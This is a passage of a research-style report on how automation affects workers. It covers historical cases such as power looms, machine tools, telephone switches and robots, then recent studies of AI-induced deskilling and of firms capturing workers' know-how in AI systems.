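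Researchers also disagree about whether the pause happened. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. ITIF (2020), a US think tank that often argues against pessimism about technology, cites figures from Nicholas Crafts in which wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by 16%. By those figures, wages grew slowly mainly because output per worker did too. The choice of dates explains part of the disagreement. Crafts's period ends in 1820 and includes three decades before 1800, when wages kept up with output by Allen's own estimates. The gap in Allen's series comes almost entirely from the years after 1800.

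### The weavers who ran the power looms

Power looms automated the motions of weaving, but weavers still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and watch for faults, usually on several looms at once. The economic historian James Bessen explains in *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008) that a stopped loom produces nothing until a weaver attends to it. A beginner might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, and needed six months or more to become fully productive.

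Bessen used the payroll records of a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, that kept essentially the same looms from 1835 to 1855. The average weaver went from tending 1.8 looms to 3.4, and each loom still produced nearly as much cloth per hour. Output per weaver grew by 2.9% a year, or about 77% over the twenty years. After accounting for learning on the job, Bessen found that technical improvements to the mill could explain growth of at most 0.3% a year.

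Harder work alone does not seem to explain why the weavers produced more, though some historians of Lowell have described the extra looms as plain exploitation. Bessen tests the effort explanation against what happened after 1842, when the mill gave each weaver a third loom. The weavers could not keep up, and the managers had to slow the looms by about 15%. Piece rates stayed the same for the first few months, then fell by a total of 28% in two steps. If effort had been the cause, output should have been highest while the rate was highest, but it picked up only in early 1844, after about a year and a half of practice. Weavers may well have worked harder too, but the delay is hard to explain without learning.

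Weavers became more skilled as their job was mechanised, the opposite of what Braverman would predict. Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, concludes that mechanisation eliminated some of the weaver's skills and raised the return to those that remained. Yet at the Lowell mill, hourly pay rose by only 9.6% between 1835 and 1855, about an eighth of the percentage rise in output.

Bessen (2015) attributes such delays to the market for the new skills. While a technology is young, each firm uses it differently, so what an operator learns at one firm is worth little at another, and other employers don't bid for experienced people. In the terms of the bargaining model, the Lowell weaver had become much more valuable to the mill without getting a better outside option. The mill also had to recover the cost of training, since it lost output while each new weaver learned. Bessen (2003),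 in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, finds that after 1842 the Lowell mills hired fewer farm girls who would soon go home and more local residents, including illiterate Irish immigrants. These new hires learned more slowly but stayed longer.

American weavers' wages barely moved between 1830 and 1860 but then more than doubled by 1900, according to *Does the historical record suggests that today’s wage stagnation is temporary?* (2015), a short summary of Bessen's research. Wages were rising in general by then, but Bessen finds that weavers' pay rose faster than other workers', as would be expected if mills had begun to compete for people who knew a standard machine. The number of factory weaving jobs also grew. Cheaper weaving lowered the price of cloth, and customers bought so much more of it that mills needed extra weavers even though each yard took a small fraction of the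 labour it once had.

### Who programs the machine tool?

The power loom's designers had little choice about which tasks to leave for people. But there were at least two ways to automate the same job on machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers chose between these methods partly for the sake of control.

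General Electric and other firms developed *record-playback* in the late 1940s. A machinist made one part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, which could then guide the machine through as many copies as the firm wanted. The machinist was in effect the programmer. Under *numerical control*, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape as numbers. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, began developing numerical control with US Air Force money in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a machine in 1952. The Air Force later paid for its contractors to install more than a hundred of the machines.

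Manufacturers adopted numerical control, and record-playback almost disappeared. In Noble's view, record-playback would have suited much ordinary work and cost less, but it left machinists with the knowledge of production and control over its pace. Managers wanted both in the office, and so did the engineers who designed the systems.

The technical reply is that the Air Force needed parts that record-playback could not make well. Aircraft parts can have curved surfaces defined by equations, which no machinist can follow accurately by hand. A recording also reproduces the machinist's mistakes, and a small design change can mean making the part again to get a new tape. These are good reasons for an aircraft manufacturer to prefer numerical control, whatever it thinks of its machinists. They are weaker for a shop that makes simple brackets, so Noble's case is stronger there. Noble has extensive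 evidence that managers wanted control over machinists, but those managers could also have been right about the engineering.

It was hard to take control of the work away from operators. Tapes contained errors, tools wore down and castings varied, so an operator who only pressed the button soon produced scrap. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, the union and the company fought during the 1960s over how much to pay people who ran the new lathes. An experiment there gave operators more responsibility from 1968, but Noble reports that the company ended it despite the results because managers disliked losing authority. In the 1970s, small computers on the machines made it practical to write and correct programs on the shop floor. *Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (1983), by Arndt Sorge and colleagues, found that West German factories more often left programming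 to their skilled machinists, while British ones tended to give it to a separate department. The same machine could therefore make an operator's job more or less skilled, depending on how the employer organised the work.

This history says more about skill than about pay, since nobody can observe what machinists would have earned if record-playback had prevailed.

### The telephone operators

Mechanical switches took over nearly all of the telephone operator's work. In 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and most of its operators were young, white, American-born women who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in more than half of its network. Callers took over part of the operator's work by dialling numbers themselves.

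AT&T converted one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could measure the effects by comparing cities that switched early with similar cities that had not yet switched. They dated the conversions using company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Most of the study covers 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They also followed individual women from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who changed their names when they married.

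When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The women who already had the job suffered most. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than operators of the same age and background in cities that had kept manual switchboards, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry. Many would have left work within ten years anyway, which limits the average loss, but the women who had wanted a career lost one of the few jobs open to them that could become one.

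Employment did not fall among young women who came of working age after the change. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, and more took food service jobs, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that local wages fell significantly, though wage data for the period are limited. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new demand that arose in response to the supply of available workers.

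The timing helped make up for the lost jobs, since American offices were already hiring more women every year and operators were only about 2% of employed women aged 16 to 25. The losses were harder to make up in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had weakened demand. AT&T had also been slow to begin automating. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, explains that operators were so closely involved in everything else the company did that it had to reorganise itself before it could replace them.

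### Industrial robots in the United States

Robots affected many jobs in many factories at once, so nobody can date the change as precisely as the arrival of the dial telephone. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

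If a fifth of an area's workers make cars, and the car industry adds 10 robots per thousand workers while other industries add none, the area's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. Firms may buy robots because local business is good or bad, and either would distort the results. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used how fast each industry had adopted robots in five European countries, which local conditions in America could hardly have influenced.

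One extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by about 0.4 percentage points, and wages by about 0.8%, compared with an area that had no exposure to robots. The national effect should be smaller because cheaper goods from the exposed area benefit people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for this using a model of trade between areas, and estimate that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered the national share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added roughly one robot per thousand workers in the period, so these national estimates are also close to the total loss, which was small compared with the weavers' losses.

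The estimates depend heavily on what else was happening in places that made cars, because car makers owned a large share of the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that exposed areas had not been doing worse before 1990, and that the results hold when they allow for competition from Chinese imports. By contrast, Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages without a significant fall in total employment, although less skilled workers did a smaller share of the hours. Feigenbaum and Gross note that, in research on individual firms, those that automate can end up hiring more people. Employment in the whole area can still fall, because an automating firm may grow by taking customers from rivals, who then cut jobs.

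Germany is a useful comparison because it had far more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany, but that service jobs grew enough to offset the loss. Workers already in the factories mostly stayed with their employers and took on different tasks, while fewer young people got manufacturing jobs.

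### How long the gains took

Telephone switches in America hurt existing operators, while the next generation found other work. Robots in Germany largely spared existing workers but eliminated entry-level jobs. Job security probably accounts for much of the difference, since German workers had strong employment protection and works councils, while AT&T had a young workforce with high turnover and could shrink it as operators left. American dockworkers later negotiated similar protection for themselves when shipping containers arrived.

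How long workers waited for higher pay varied even more. Handloom weavers' pay never recovered. The average British worker waited until the 1830s or 1840s, if Allen's figures are right, and an American power-loom weaver until after 1860. Women who started work after their city's telephone exchange had switched to dial apparently did not wait at all, though the wage data are thin. Demand from other employers seems to explain these differences better than the speed of automation does. AT&T removed operators' jobs within a city far more abruptly than mill owners replaced handlooms, but American offices in the 1920s needed typists, whereas many of Britain's 240,000 handloom weavers lived in Lancashire, where no other industry was booming. The telephone study gives the best evidence for this, because the machine was the same everywhere and lost jobs were harder to replace where other demand for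 workers was weak.

There are at least three explanations for why wages caught up when they did. Allen credits the accumulation of capital, and Bessen the spread of standard skills that workers could take to another employer. Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to new kinds of work, which became common in Britain only after about 1850, and to workers' power to demand a share of the gains. Timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of these things were changing in the same decades. Parliament had lifted its ban on unions in 1824, shortly before wages began to rise. Weavers' pay rose relative to other workers' pay, which favours Bessen's account because more capital alone would have raised everyone's wages. However, this evidence comes from a single occupation.

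On any of these accounts, the people who went through the change were often not the ones who gained from it. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 by 1840. Few of the young women who learned to run three looms at Lowell in 1842 could still have been weaving when the mills began to pay well for it.

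## Do people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when AI does part of their work?

The weavers at Lowell needed about a year and a half of practice before they could keep a third loom running. AI can take practice away from people who already have a skill and from people who are still learning it. An experienced doctor who relies on software to spot abnormalities may get worse at spotting them, which is *decay*. A trainee who has always had the software may never learn to spot them, which is *missed learning*. There is much less evidence on decay because researchers have to follow experienced people for months to detect it, whereas they can test for missed learning in an hour with paid volunteers.

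### Endoscopists with the software switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

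Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced this software. They compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

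This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The season had changed, detection rates may already have been drifting, and the patients may have been different. A difference in patients is the most worrying possibility, because once the centres had the software, only some patients still had a colonoscopy without it. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, notes that Budzyń and colleagues don't fully describe how patients ended up in that group.

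Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With software | After |
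|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced group's rate was higher in the last phase mostly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the 476 procedures in that phase.

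The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A habit like that could carry over to the next patient and then fade. But the Norwegian study is weak evidence against decay. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The results for that group also don't rule out a fall of up to a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp, close to the 31% fall estimated in the Polish study. Neither study provides much evidence about the effects of years of use.

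### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study connected with the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers to test whether people learn less when they can use AI. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. A random half could consult a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

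The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although it is about 15% of the available points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need when they supervise AI-written code. The programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to find faults.

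Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
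| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

A larger set of experiments gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 1,222 people on fractions and reading. In one experiment, 585 adults worked through fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of them and the other group solved 77%. An earlier version of the experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding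 participants probably left more weak solvers in the AI group.

Most people with the AI had asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had ignored the AI solved 89%. The people who ignored it had the same practice as the group without AI, which solved about 77%, so they probably differed in some way that the short pretest missed, such as how much they cared about doing well. Some of the overall gap may reflect effort more than knowledge, because pay did not depend on the answers and adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes.

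Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided self-selection by randomly assigning which AI nearly a thousand high-school students used to practise mathematics: ordinary GPT-4, a version that withheld solutions and prompted students to do their own working, or none. Catrinescu reports that ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. The restricted version raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. Both versions used the same model, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that learning depends on how people use AI.

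AI may even improve learning if it adds to practice instead of replacing it. This seems to have happened with novice support agents whose assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a university economics course in which students received tutor-checked, AI-generated podcasts and study guides for half of the material. Marks on that half rose by 2.34 out of 50 relative to the other half, mostly among the weakest students. The average gain depends heavily on a few very low marks from the year before, and students may have moved revision time to the half with better materials.

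Learners can be poor judges of how much they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage when they later played alone. Yet they rated their success in the unaided rounds more highly than people who had never had help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, scores with AI also overstated how well people did afterwards without it. An employer who sees only assisted work would likewise overestimate what workers can do alone.

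Nobody knows how long these effects last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the experiments do not establish lasting skill loss, and cites one that found no later decline. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, with nearly three years of records from a commercial maths platform, and finds that students have studied and learned less since the release of ChatGPT. That study did not control who used AI, so it infers AI's role from which problems a chatbot could easily answer and which students had supervision.

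### The rare hard cases

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including the job of taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of the work and requires good practice, but automation has removed the everyday work that gave operators that practice. Bainbridge observed that the first operators of an automated plant can cope because they used to run it by hand, but later operators will not have that experience.

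In Autor and Thompson's model, experts earn more when machines take over their easier tasks, but the model takes the supply of experts as given. If people become experts by doing the easier tasks first, automating those tasks also reduces the number of future experts.

Catrinescu models a firm in which juniors do the tasks that AI covers and seniors do the rest. Juniors can become seniors only through unaided practice on work that the AI doesn't cover. As the AI improves, less of that work remains, and what remains is the hardest. In the main simulation the firm runs short of seniors in 2032, but it loses only 1.5% of its tasks to the shortage by 2035 and 9% by 2050, so managers would have little reason to worry at first. The firm could nearly eliminate the shortage by giving juniors hard work without AI and accepting worse results in the meantime. These results follow almost directly from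 the assumption that routine work and AI-assisted work teach no judgement. If juniors learned even a little from either, the shortage would be smaller or come later.

### Paying for knowledge with labour

Juniors may find it hard to get that training, because they have little except routine work to offer in exchange. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models this exchange. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and picks up that expert's *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that nobody can fully write down. The novice then starts the next period as skilled as that expert was.

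Novices want to learn from the best experts, so they accept lower wages to work for them. But wages can't go below zero, and novices have no savings. They also can't borrow against their future earnings, because a lender can't repossess know-how. So the best experts have more applicants than places.

Suppose a city's best lawyer employs ten juniors, and AI then takes over enough of the routine work that the lawyer needs only six. The other four go to work for less able lawyers, some of whom could not afford to hire anyone before. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine work better and more lawyers are in business. But the best lawyer's know-how now passes to six people instead of ten, and those six will train the next generation. Growth can slow even though every junior still has a job. The four might gladly have offered something in return for staying, but all they had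 to offer was the work that AI had taken over.

The effect reverses if AI cuts supervision time so much that the lawyer can take on more cases and needs more than ten juniors. New kinds of work for juniors would also help. Ide thinks displacement better fits the early evidence, which includes weaker employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but accepts that little direct evidence shows which experts juniors now work for. Novices in the model also learn only from their mentor, so the model leaves out anything AI might teach them.

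Real novices can choose a different career. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, uses LinkedIn résumés to estimate which early jobs prepare people for which later ones. A programmer, for example, may learn what a software manager needs to know. If AI lowers the rewards of starting as a programmer, fewer young people will do so, and the smaller supply of programmers will support their pay. In Gaur's model, these choices reduce automation's effect on relative wages and spread the gains more evenly between people with different skills. Young women adjusted similarly after dial telephones arrived, when some became typists instead of telephone operators.

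A different first job doesn't help someone who has already spent years in the exposed one. In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can also lead firms to automate the occupations its workers used to move into, presumably because fewer people arrive with the right experience.

### AI that learns from people who rely on AI

Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, considers a cost that one person's reliance on AI imposes on others. Workers in Cai's model try to judge something that keeps changing, such as market conditions. Their expertise is the precision of their judgement, and without AI it changes as follows:

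1 / expertise next period = ρ² / (expertise now + what today's work teaches) + drift

The constant ρ, between zero and one, measures how far today's conditions persist, and drift measures how much new change arrives. Because old knowledge goes out of date, workers have to keep learning to maintain their current skill level. Those with more expertise learn more from each task. Delegating a task to AI improves today's output but teaches the worker much less.

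The result is a tipping point in skill. Workers who start above it find it worthwhile to do much of the work themselves, and they become experts. Workers below it delegate to AI, lose skill, and eventually have too little of their career left to rebuild that skill. Recent graduates are likely to start below the tipping point.

The AI learns from records of what workers do. When a worker accepts its suggestion, the new record mostly repeats what the AI has already learned, so the shared training data gets worse. Individual workers don't take this damage into account, so they all delegate too much. In Cai's simulation, average reliance on AI reaches 0.88 on a scale from zero to one when all newcomers start with low skill. A planner who took account of the damage to the shared data would choose 0.39.

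In the long run the planner's economy is about 12% better off, but only after years of lower output while people rebuild their skills. Once Cai counts those years, the gain is only about 0.3%. Even the planner leaves some workers dependent on AI, because retraining them would cost more than it was worth.

Cai expects the problem to be smaller where an AI system can check its answers without people, as in formal mathematics, and larger in work such as legal analysis, where results are slow to appear and open to dispute. Catrinescu suggests that Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions and a source of training data for early language models, may be a real example. It received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. This shows that people can stop producing shared data quickly, although the decline began before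 language models existed. It doesn't show that the decline has harmed AI systems, which can learn a good deal about coding by running code.

### Freelancers who check the machine's work

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that freelancers are already losing both skill and pay. It is a position paper, and its main evidence is an interview study that Rajpal has not yet published. The freelancers interviewed report that clients now produce first drafts with AI and hire people to correct them, for less than they used to pay for original work. A writer who spends the day correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. Rajpal expects AI agents to take over the corrections too, which would leave these freelancers without their old skill or a new one.

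Translators went through a similar change before generative AI. Many moved from translating texts to correcting machine translations at lower rates, although correcting a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than writing a new one. If Rajpal is right about the difficulty, the job requires as much skill as before, and clients are wrong to think it requires less. The low rates are more likely to last where clients can't recognise bad corrections, since clients who can should eventually pay more for good ones.

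UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* describes a working paper which found that, where AI can do much of the work, clients now choose freelancers more on price and less on experience. This supports Rajpal's claim about pay, but it doesn't show that the freelancers have become less skilled.

### When lost skill costs an operator money

Losing a skill does little harm when workers no longer need it. Telephone operators had little use for switchboard skills once callers dialled for themselves. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a programmer can now fix small syntax errors by asking an AI one question. The decline among the Polish endoscopists, if it was real, mattered because some patients still had colonoscopies without the software.

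Losing a skill weakens an operator's bargaining position when it worsens their outside option. Suppose a support agent is worth 5,000 a month to the deployer, and the two of them split evenly whatever exceeds the agent's outside option:

pay = outside option + ½ × (5,000 − outside option)

A rival firm that doesn't use AI would pay the agent 3,800 a month, so the agent earns 4,400. After two years of approving the AI's replies, the agent can no longer settle disputes alone and could get only 3,200 elsewhere. The agent's pay falls to 4,100, even though they are just as productive with the AI. The deployer saves 300 a month, at least until the AI fails and nobody in the office can settle a dispute.

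If the rival used the same AI, the agent could still earn 3,800 there, and the lost skill would make no difference. So operators who depend on a chatbot anyone can rent are in a better position than those who depend on a system only their employer has.

The number of people who lose the skill also matters. An agent who loses it alone becomes easy to replace with a better one, but if almost every agent loses it, people who still have it become scarce. That could favour people who trained before AI arrived. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas finds that the pay premium for experience has been rising in occupations exposed to AI (reported in Fortune, 2026). A shortage of trained successors would take longer to appear, however, and Davis instead attributes the rise to AI making experienced workers more productive by taking over their lesser tasks.

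Scarce skill still earns workers nothing extra if employers cannot tell who has it, and AI-assisted work makes it harder to tell. Testing workers without AI may help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Users whose work showed more signs of AI improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite contests that ban it. The study's interpretation is that people who use AI alongside practice tend to qualify for these contests, while those who use it instead of practice do not. An operator who passes such a test can show a rival employer proof of skill and use the rival's offer to negotiate with their current employer, even if that employer never switches the AI off.

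## How does workers' know-how pass into systems that others own?

Workers can keep all their skills and still lose bargaining power if someone else obtains a working copy of what they know. Employers have long kept the reports, designs and customer files that their staff produce, but most of the judgement behind that work used to leave with the worker, because much of it was tacit. AI systems can learn some of this judgement from records of people at work, even when those people could not explain it.

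### What the best support agents taught the assistant

The clearest evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) covers 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. From late 2020 the company gradually gave many of them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had further trained one of OpenAI's GPT language models on past support chats, each labelled with how it had turned out and whether the company considered the agent a top performer.

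Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each agent's output with that of colleagues who didn't have it yet. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth solved no more per hour and a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems than before. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Managers influenced who got the assistant first, which could bias the comparison, but an early pilot that selected agents at random gave similar results.

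Agents kept some of the improvement when the assistant failed, which it occasionally did for minutes or hours. They still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it. This gain grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that the weaker agents had learned something. These agents still held the conversation themselves and saw how customers reacted, which may be why they learned more than people who ask a chatbot for a finished answer.

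The best agents had the least to gain from the assistant, although it was trained on their chats. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses, which managers put at 20–40% of take-home pay and which usually depended on targets such as chats per hour. An agent whose output rose by a third could therefore hope for a bigger bonus, unlike a top agent. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, and they could not see whether the company later changed its targets, cut the pay premium for experienced agents or hired less skilled ones. The study therefore shows that know-how moved between workers, but not who got the money.

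The top agents also followed the suggestions more often over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. That could make the training data worse, as in Cai's model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant's quality during the study. They also ask whether companies should pay workers for the data that trains such systems.

### Bargaining against a copy of yourself

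Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, a draft paper, model what this kind of training does to pay. A firm employs the same workers for two periods. In the first, they reveal some of their know-how as they work, and the firm uses the records to train an AI. In the second, the firm bargains with each worker again. If they fail to agree, the firm can use the AI in that worker's job, perhaps with an unskilled person operating it. The AI improves the firm's outside option, so it can lower pay without replacing anyone:

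second-period pay = worker's bargaining share × (worker's output − AI's output without the worker)

Suppose two workers each produce 10 and split it equally with the firm, so each earns 5. The firm then trains an AI on either worker's records, and the AI could produce 6 in the job of a worker who left. Each worker now adds only 4 to what the firm could get without them, and earns half of that, or 2. Total output is still 20, but the firm's profit rises from 10 to 16 even though the AI has done no work.

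In the example, letting each worker own their data and decide whether to sell it achieves nothing. If one worker refuses, the firm trains the AI on the other's records, and the AI still produces 6. If the two workers decide together, they can leave the firm with no AI, and pay returns to 5. But about two-thirds of the workers whom Cullen and colleagues asked liked individual ownership, while 46% liked joint ownership.

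The gap is wider if the AI is better than the workers and would produce 12 in each job.

| Who controls the records | Pay per worker, AI produces 6 | Pay per worker, AI produces 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes any (no AI) | 5 | 5 |
| The firm | 2 | 0 |
| Each worker separately | 2 | 0 |
| The workers jointly | 5 | 6 |

In the bottom right case, the two jobs produce 24, and the workers and the firm get 12 each. The firm earns more than the 10 it would make without AI, but less than the 24 it would keep if it controlled the records.

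Individual ownership does help when workers' records are not interchangeable. If each worker's records contributed 3 of the 6 that the AI produces, a worker who withdrew them would leave the firm with an AI that produced only 3, and that worker could earn (10 − 3)/2 = 3.50. So an expert who knows things that no colleague knows may do reasonably well by selling their records individually.

Owning the records may also hurt the firm. Workers who expect the AI to weaken their position have a reason to hold back what they know in the first period, for example by documenting less or by discussing problems where the firm can't record them. If they lose nothing by holding back, they reveal nothing, first-period output collapses and the AI never becomes useful. Everyone is then worse off than without AI, and the firm would gain by promising not to train on its workers' records, if the workers believed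 the promise.

These results assume that the workers have no other job to go to, that they can't fix future pay in advance, and that the firm can't write a contract for know-how it has never seen. The paper's proof that individual ownership can leave workers worse off than having no AI also assumes at least three workers with identical skills. With only two, each could recover part of the loss in the first period, because the firm would pay extra for a second set of records.

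The case for joint ownership also assumes that the group acts as one. The support agents might have disagreed, since a novice who expected to solve a third more problems an hour had good reason to release the chats, while a top agent had good reason to refuse. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in skill could cause serious friction within a union. Their model also has only one firm. If the firm could buy an equally good AI trained on people elsewhere, its own workers could refuse together and still earn 2.

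### Do workers hold back?

To see whether workers would withhold know-how, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers in early 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a random half, the video also explained that AI can learn these tasks from records of employees doing them. The table shows how many then said they were unwilling to give their employer each item listed.

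| Unwilling to provide | Not told about training | Told about training |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Detailed documentation of their work | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Additional monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Work-related messages on personal accounts | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Work-related prompts from personal AI accounts | 17.9% | 24.0% |

Refusals rose by about a third across all items combined, although most people in both groups were still willing to share. Among the individual items, only the rise for documentation was statistically significant. Respondents were also only saying what they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them.

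The researchers tried to get closer to real behaviour by using the participants' second job, answering surveys. They asked for permission to train an AI survey-taker on the participants' answers, and 95% of the uninformed group agreed, against 92% of the informed group. They then asked how much people would want to be paid for a 100-minute survey designed to train such an AI. The uninformed group asked for $49 on average, while people who had been reminded that the researchers might use someone else's data asked for $37. The amounts varied a great deal, but the drop is what the model predicts when each person sells their data alone.

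A later version of the study offered money for the data and found a larger effect. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, it offered a different sample of 971 people a $10 bonus each for their past survey data. Among those who had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. But survey answers are very different from professional judgement, and refusing a stranger's $10 is easier than refusing a manager.

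In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. A language model summarised the know-how in their work, and each person decided whether to release it to a company library. People were less willing to release it if AI systems would reuse it than if other professionals would. Their reasons also changed, from wanting to help colleagues to fear of losing control or being replaced. The sample is small, and nobody's actual job was at stake.

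### One correction, from log to model

Workers who want to withdraw their know-how from an AI system may find that nobody can remove it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) defines *expertise capture* as the absorption of workers' knowledge and judgement into AI resources that an organisation controls. Its example is a support worker who rejects an AI assistant's reply and instead grants the customer an approved exception for hardship. The example is hypothetical, but each step uses a known technique.

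| Step | What the company now has | Can it remove this worker's part? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | The AI's reply, the correction and the worker's name | Yes, if it keeps track of copies |
| 2. Approved example | A model answer that the assistant looks up in similar cases | Usually, if the records show who wrote it |
| 3. Preference pair | A training record that marks the correction as better than the AI's reply | Usually, while it is still a separate record |
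| 4. Adapter | A small add-on to the AI model, trained on many workers' pairs | No, it can only delete the whole adapter |
| 5. Successor | A later assistant that includes what the adapter learned | No, and deleting the earlier files does not change it |

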